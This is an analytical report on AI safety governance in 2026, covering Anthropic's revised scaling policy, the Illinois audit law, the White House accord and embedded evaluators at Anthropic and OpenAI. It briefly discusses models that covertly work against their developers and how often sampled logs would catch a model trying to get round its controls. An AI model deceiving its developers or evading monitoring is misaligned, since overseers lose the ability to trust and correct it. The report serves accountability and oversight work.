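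Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far if Anthropic is right that the old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, but that is the company's own account.

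Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

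Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July. In July it clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. The explanation is coherent, but the change resolves an ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to cross. Outsiders can judge the change because Anthropic publishes a list of its revisions.

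The new policy relies more on explanation. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and say where it has removed text. If part of its case for going ahead is that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must describe those rivals' safeguards and its own efforts to obtain regulation. If that argument is a major part of the case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and either the company's leaders or the trust judge the public version to be significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

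Any precise threshold for a fast-changing technology is likely to become outdated, and a vague one lets the company decide whether it has been crossed. Narrower thresholds may last longer. It is also easier for officers to set an acceptable error rate for a tool that reads satellite images than for anyone to define a dangerous level of general ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticises the Pentagon for lacking standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It proposes setting them before a contract is awarded, having the department's own staff attack the system, and testing again after it enters service. Hegseth's aim of fielding new models within 30 days would leave little time for such tests.

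### Audits by law and by agreement

By early December 2026, one American state had passed a law requiring audits of advanced AI developers, and the companies had made several voluntary promises.

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | What the public sees | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | A summary and the redacted audit report | Enacted in July; audits start in 2028 |
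| White House accord | The company | No duty to publish among its four main commitments | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Reporting standards not settled when it named the first | Accenture named; METR given access |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Assessors' findings, subject to confidentiality terms | Pilots announced in mid-November |

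In every row the developer picks the assessor, which is the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's rules resemble those of California and New York but also require an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this requirement on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and explain what kind of material it removed and why.

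The act contains a version of each safeguard, but the developer keeps much of the control. The developer sets its own thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak plan. The developer can also change the plan if it publishes a justification within 30 days, which is roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily in February. The developer also writes the summary of the audit, although readers will also have the auditor's report. The act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody yet knows whether a court would call a selective but accurate summary misleading.

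As drafted in 2025, California's bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. The state planned to open the register by January 2027. The register could expose auditors who repeatedly approve bad systems, but developers could still choose the most lenient auditor on it. It also would not show how many evaluations a company had run, because it would list only auditors.

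The White House accord is much looser than the Illinois act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the outside auditors or prescribe a common method. The findings go to a committee of the company's board. A company could therefore use the audit in the way Boswell calls legitimising, by announcing that it has an auditor without revealing what the auditor found.

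On 3 December officials met the six signatories and set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make failure easier to notice, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

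### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to do this work, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the point is sound. A company that decides which version outsiders may test limits what they can find, even if they report it honestly.

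In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. In October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access and was discussing pilots in which non-profits would fund the work themselves.

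OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some of its findings.

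Critics replied that this was not employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

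The publication terms are better than this criticism suggests. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. These terms partly meet Grossman and Milgrom's conditions, because readers will know that OpenAI has withheld information, though not whether it did so to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

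Even a candid assessor may miss problems because it can afford to read only some of a model's records. If 1 in 1,000 records shows the model trying to get round its controls, a team that reads 500 at random will miss every example about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). It would need to read about 3,000 to bring that below 5 per cent. This calculation doesn't apply if the company picks the records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar complaint about METR's work at Anthropic: "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Assessors can use AI to read more, but the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack warned that its AI helpers had much worse judgement than human researchers.

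Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk, because even an evaluator with access to every file may need someone to point out which ones to read. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A company has to protect its secrets, and the public record does not settle who was right. But one of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.
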